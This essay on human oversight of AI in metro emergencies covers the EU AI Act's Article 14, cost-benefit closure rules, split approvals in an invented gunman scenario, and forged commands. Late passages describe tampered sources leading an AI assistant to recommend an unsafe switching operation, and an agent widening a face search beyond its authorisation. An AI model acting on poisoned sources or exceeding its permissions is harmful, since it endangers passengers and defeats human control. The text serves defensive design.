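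Sharma and Pursiainen mainly argue that AI may handle surprises badly, because it learns from past data and a crisis may resemble nothing in that data. The system may then fail to act, act wrongly or repeat a response that suited an earlier event. But people also perform worse in a crisis, because stress narrows their attention and too much information overwhelms them. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore want systems that can switch between modes or run several at once. For transport, they recommend supervision in routine operation, and human approval or command in emergencies.

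The proposal draws on earlier research and standards, not on a trial. Its argument about surprise fits an attack better than an earthquake. If BART applied the recommendation for transport emergencies literally, its trains would wait for a person to approve braking, although under the first row of the table they could brake at once. The choice of mode should therefore depend on the action as well as on whether there is an emergency.

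Switching modes during an emergency is also hard, because the controller who takes over needs to know which trains the software has stopped, which commands it has sent and which are still pending. Without this information, the controller might release a train that the software was holding for a good reason.

CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because the models can generate plausible but false information. They advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They also want operators to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, which staff can do only if they still practise it.

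This advice is voluntary and a year old. Better models may weaken the objection that they invent information. But even an accurate model cannot account for a passenger in a tunnel whom no sensor or person has reported. A metro can also use a language model to summarise emergency calls and a simple, tested rule to hold the trains.

The agencies prefer a design in which the control network sends data to the AI but the AI has no permanent connection back into that network. In a metro, the AI would receive the position of every train but could not move one, and a controller would enter its recommendation by hand. This takes several seconds, but someone who took over the AI could not use it to control the trains. If the delay matters, the metro could build one channel that accepts only a request to hold a train at a platform.

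### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act imposes its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of these duties. Under Article 14(1), providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Article 14(3) requires oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the organisation using it.

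Article 14(4) lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate.

| Ability | Example in a metro control room |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Knowing that nobody has tested the camera software in smoke |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Seeing how many of last month's alerts were false |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knowing that a similarity score of 0.64 is not a 64% chance of a match |
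| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Keeping open a station that the software proposes to close |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping the software while trains wait at platforms |

None of these four paragraphs requires a person to approve an action beforehand. A provider could comply by letting the software act while a trained operator watches, if that level of oversight suits the risk.

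The last ability is the hardest to design for software that controls several things at once. If an operator presses "stop", the face search should end, but the trains should stay where they are, because releasing them could send them towards an attacker. One button therefore has to put different parts of the system into different states, and the operator needs to know which state each part will enter.

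Whether a metro's software counts as high-risk depends partly on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Point 2 covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. RTR, an Austrian regulator, gives the same list, which does not include railways. The European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, classes AI that monitors road traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. Software that holds metro trains is not high-risk under point 2, but rail safety law still applies to it.

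A coordinating system could still be high-risk because of its other functions. Annex III separately covers remote face identification and the evaluation of emergency calls. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), linked components, including agents that work together, count as one system if together they serve a high-risk use and materially influence a decision about an individual. A supplier could not avoid the rules by selling the face search and the planning software as two modules, unless they were genuinely separate. The system would also remain high-risk if a person had to approve its output.

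The general part of the draft also covers software sold for almost any purpose. The European Commission would treat such software as high-risk if the provider did not clearly and consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed police using the product to find people.

The draft leaves a gap in camera tracking because the Act's biometric rules do not cover following someone by a red scarf, which is not biometric data. An agent without permission for a face search could therefore still follow a suspect by their clothes, so the terms of an authorisation should cover following a person by any method.

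These guidelines are not binding, and the oversight duties are not yet in force. National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public authority that installed a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 14. The ban on live facial recognition and its exceptions already apply.

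### When an alert justifies closing a station

The law requires oversight but does not tell a manager when an alert is strong enough to act on. The simplest rule is to close if the chance of a real threat, *p*, exceeds the cost of closing, *C*, divided by the harm that closing would avert, *H*:

p > C / H

Here *C* is the cost of any closure, whether or not the threat is real. The formula for slowing trains in an earthquake included only the cost of needless slowdowns, so it looked slightly different.

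Suppose a metro gets 100 alerts, of which two are real. Each closure causes 1 unit of harm, and closing in time for a real threat averts 50 units. The chance that an alert is real is 2%, and *C* / *H* is also 2%, so under the rule, closing and staying open are equally good. If the metro closes for every alert, it averts 100 units of harm and causes 100, so the net benefit is 0.

Suppose a person checks each alert first and passes 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. On average, the metro then closes for 1.8 real threats and 9.8 false alerts, and these closures cause 11.6 units of harm. They would avert 90 units if checking caused no delay, so the net benefit depends on how much the delay reduces that figure.

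| Policy | Harm averted | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never close | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close for every alert | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Check first; delay loses a fifth of the benefit | 72 | 11.6 | About 60 |
| Check first; delay loses nine tenths of the benefit | 9 | 11.6 | About −3 |

In this example, checking is worthwhile until the delay removes about 87% of the benefit. For a threat that will take effect within seconds, even a good checker may be too slow.

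A milder automatic first step, such as holding trains at platforms, is worth having only where waiting does a lot of harm. Suppose the software holds trains for every alert and each hold does 0.1 units of harm, so the 100 holds do 10 units in total. If the holds cut the loss from delay from nine tenths to a fifth, the net benefit rises from about −3 to about 50. But if the delay would have lost only a fifth without them, they reduce the net benefit from about 60 to about 50.

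### What the rule omits

A metro will rarely have the numbers this rule requires, because attacks are so rare that it cannot tell from its own records whether 1% or 3% of alerts are real. If one of the 100 alerts were a real threat, closing for all of them would have a net benefit of −50; if three were, it would be +50. CISA and its partners sensibly advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of true ones, but an operator that has had hardly any true alarms can estimate that ratio only within a wide range.

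The harm done by closing a station also varies. Closing an empty station at midnight does little harm, while closing a full one in the rush hour may cause a crush on the stairs. Repeated false closures may teach passengers to ignore instructions. A single total of these harms does not show who suffers them, such as a wheelchair user who cannot walk to the next station.

Most importantly, the rule treats every harm as something that can be traded off. Suppose an official sets the harm of a face scan at one ten-thousandth of a unit per passenger. Scanning 10,000 people then counts as 1 unit of harm, the same as closing the station, so the rule would approve the scan whenever it would approve a closure with the same benefit. The official could get almost any answer by changing the harm assigned to each scan.

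Rights limit what officials may do, however large the expected benefit. A face search needs a lawful purpose, a specific person to look for and approval from someone authorised to give it. Police may not arrest someone solely because the software found a match, even if arresting everyone it matched would do more good than harm on average.

A defender of the rule could reply that proportionality also involves weighing benefits against harms, and that numbers at least make the weighing open to criticism. That is a good reason to use the rule to choose among lawful actions, such as holding trains for two minutes or ten, but not to decide which actions are lawful.

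### A suspected attacker in the metro

Imagine a metro in an EU country that has passed a law allowing live facial recognition. At 17:40 a passenger at Market station calls on the emergency intercom and reports a man with a gun. A platform camera shows people running. The coordinating software drafts four commands: hold trains, close the station, search for the man's face and send his location to police officers.

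Each command needs a separate decision. The times below are illustrative, and a real operator would set them from drills.

| | Hold trains | Close the station | Switch on face search | Share a location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Safety director, through a rule signed in advance | Metro duty manager | Duty judge | Police incident commander |
| Deputy | Deputy safety director, for changes to the rule | Senior controller | Second duty judge | Second police commander |
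| Deadline | None for starting; a controller reviews within 2 minutes | 1 minute, then 1 minute for the deputy | 15 minutes, including the deputy's time | 30 seconds, then 30 seconds for the deputy |
| If nobody answers | Hold continues; software alerts a second controller | Entrances close; exits stay open | No search, unless the urgent exception applies | Software sends no location |
| Scope | Trains due at Market, held at the previous platform | Market station | One man, on cameras at Market and the two neighbouring stations | His current position, for officers at the incident |
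| Expiry | Review every 5 minutes; trains do not restart by themselves | 30 minutes, then the network director decides | 1 hour, then the search stops | 10 minutes, then sharing stops |
| Release | Either controller, after police confirm the route is safe | Duty manager, after police search the station | Police, once they find him or the threat ends | Commander, with a message to every recipient |
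| Record | Alert, trains held, each review | Reason, evidence and times | Picture, cameras, number of faces scanned, alerts and results | Recipients, times and officers' actions |

The software can hold trains at platforms without waiting for human approval because a short hold there does little harm. The controller should deal first with any train already between stations, since a long stop in a tunnel is a hazard. If the track is clear, that train might run slowly through Market station without opening its doors. If the report places the gunman on a train, the rule should not apply, because the passengers need to get off.

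**Closing the station.** The duty manager decides whether to close the station because the metro runs it and can act immediately, as the Brussels operator did before the government's order reached it. Police can also ask the control room directly for a closure. If neither the manager nor the deputy answers, the software closes only the entrances, which stops more people from walking in without trapping anyone. The software should have no command for locking the exits, because although locking them might keep the suspect inside, it would also trap passengers with him.

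Police take a picture of the gunman from the platform camera, check it against the caller's description and telephone the judge to authorise a face search. Fifteen minutes is a long time to wait with a gunman at large, but officers can meanwhile follow what callers report and what camera operators see. A face search becomes most useful after he has disappeared into a crowd.

If waiting for the judge would make the search useless, police may start under the Act's urgent exception. In this design, they must ask for approval within one hour instead of the Act's 24, because a judge is on duty, and the search ends if the judge has not decided within another hour. Tracking him by his clothes needs the same permission, although the Act would not require it.

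Under the European Commission's draft, police do not need approval for a first search of recorded footage to identify an unknown suspect from evidence directly linked to the crime, but they do need approval for repeated searches that trace a known suspect's movements. A detective would probably notice when they moved from the first kind of search to the second, but a software agent could do both in a few seconds. The software therefore has to stop after identifying the suspect and wait for approval before tracing their movements.

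**Sharing a location.** Two officers separately check any face match before the commander sends the location. A false match is especially dangerous here because armed officers may run towards an innocent man, so the software sends nothing if the commander and the deputy are both busy. A camera operator who sees someone shooting can still radio officers at once, because that warning does not depend on a face match.

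When a match turns out to be wrong, everyone who received the location has to hear about it. The system should have a correction ready that names the place and describes the person officers should stop pursuing. Hawaii's officials had no correction ready when they needed to withdraw their missile alert.

The evening might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:40 | The passenger calls; the software holds two trains at the previous platforms |
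| 17:41 | The duty manager does not answer, and the senior controller closes Market |
| 17:44 | Police ring the duty judge |
| 17:50 | Police confirm the tracks are clear; a controller lets trains pass Market without stopping |
| 17:54 | The judge approves a face search until 18:54 |
| 18:06 | The software sends an alert from the next station; one officer accepts the match and the other rejects it, so the commander does not share the location |
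| 18:20 | Officers find the man from the platform, who is carrying a film prop, and switch off the search |
| 18:35 | Police finish checking Market, and the duty manager reopens it |

The trains start moving again after ten minutes, and the station reopens 45 minutes later. The search ends before its time limit because someone decides it is no longer needed. If one approval had covered all these measures, someone might have kept the trains waiting, or the cameras searching, until police had checked the whole station.

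Expiry also has to work differently for different actions. A face search can safely switch itself off, because police have other ways to look for the suspect. Somebody has to make a new decision about the trains and the station when their time limit is reached.

### Why one approval hides the intrusive actions

Replacing the four decisions with one button marked "Start attack response at Market" would be quicker and give a manager under stress less to read. But most managers who want to stop trains running towards a gunman would press it, whatever else it authorised.

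Suppose holding the trains has a net benefit of 30 and closing the station 20. The picture used for the face search is poor, so searching has a net benefit of −5 and sharing any resulting locations −10. The package of four actions still has a net benefit of 35, so a reasonable manager approves it. Approving only the first two actions would have given 50.

Using one button to approve both train and camera actions also gives one person powers that belong to several. A metro manager cannot lawfully approve a face search, and a judge does not know which trains are in a tunnel. Because the train decision must be made within seconds, that person has to decide about the cameras just as quickly, even though there may be time to ask a judge.

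Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of alerts can overwhelm operators, and four separate requests at once could do the same. In the Market design, no one person receives all four. No one needs to be asked about the trains, and the other three requests go to the metro manager, the judge and the police commander. The software can prepare all three at the same time and show each person the evidence for one decision.

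The limits have to hold even if the agent makes a mistake. Thapa and colleagues describe a "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has narrow permissions, reaches other tools only through a controlled route and needs human approval at set points. In the metro, the camera server would accept a search command only with a valid permit from the judge's office stating the person, cameras and end time. The agent could draft the permit request but not issue the permit. After the end time, the server would refuse further searches, whatever the agent sent.

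An agent may choose a step that nobody expected. For example, if its goal were to find a suspect as quickly as possible, it might decide to search more stations. A separate check at the camera server would block that search until someone approved it, and the refused command would show operators what the agent had tried to do.

### Forged and mistaken commands

In August 2023, people in Poland stopped trains by transmitting the railway's emergency stop signal by radio without authority. The system did not check who was sending the signal. There is good reason to make a stop signal easy to send, since a railway worker who sees danger ahead may have only seconds to act. But without a check on the sender, an outsider can also use the signal to disrupt the service.

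A modern system can check a digital signature, a code that shows which device or account sent a command, in a fraction of a second. This is much faster than asking a person, so urgency is a weak reason to leave signature checks out of new equipment. Old equipment is harder to change because a railway has to replace or adapt it across many trains while still running a service.

If the check fails or is unavailable, the response should depend on what the command would do. A metro might still accept an unsigned request to hold a train at a platform for two minutes, because the harm from a forgery would be small. It should reject an unsigned command to release a train, which could send trains towards danger, and an unsigned request for a person's location, which could help a stalker. It should also reject a signed command that someone has copied and sent again, so each permit needs a time and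 a number that works only once.

A signature proves where a command came from but not that the command is right. The officer in Hawaii was authorised to send alerts. If the duty manager at Market believes a hoax call, the closure order will still carry a valid signature.

AI may make hoaxes easier to produce. *Artificial Intelligence in Cities* (Fricke and Townsend-Drake, 2025), a report for a network of cities preparing for terrorism, describes a hoax call in February 2023 about a school district in Boulder Valley, Colorado, in which the caller used AI voice technology and artificial gunshots. Fricke and Townsend-Drake warn that automatically generated calls could draw emergency services to one area while a real attack happens elsewhere.

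If hoax calls add 100 false alerts to the original 100, the net benefit of closing the metro for every alert falls from 0 to −100. If a person checks each alert first, as accurately as before and with the same small delay, the net benefit falls only from about 60 to about 50. But a person who has to check twice as many alerts will probably be slower, and may start to dismiss them all.

The software could make this worse by counting ten calls as ten witnesses. If one hoaxer made them all, they are one piece of evidence. Before closing several stations, the manager should look for a different kind of evidence, such as a camera picture or a report from staff on the platform.

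An attacker could also tamper with the information an agent uses. Thapa and colleagues imagine an AI assistant at an electricity company that reads manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. Someone alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation. The operator, who is tired and short of time, accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools may then reuse the false information, which makes the error harder to contain. In a metro, a false maintenance note could similarly lead an agent to send passengers towards a blocked exit.

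A person can catch this kind of error only by seeing more than the agent's summary. The closure request should let the duty manager hear the original call, see the live camera picture and check when each piece of information arrived. If the only evidence is a note that nobody can confirm, the request should make that obvious.

The record should also show whether a person or the software issued each command. CISA and its partners advise operators to give AI an identity in the logs distinct from any ordinary user's. If the software acted through a controller's account, investigators might blame the controller for a command the controller had never seen.
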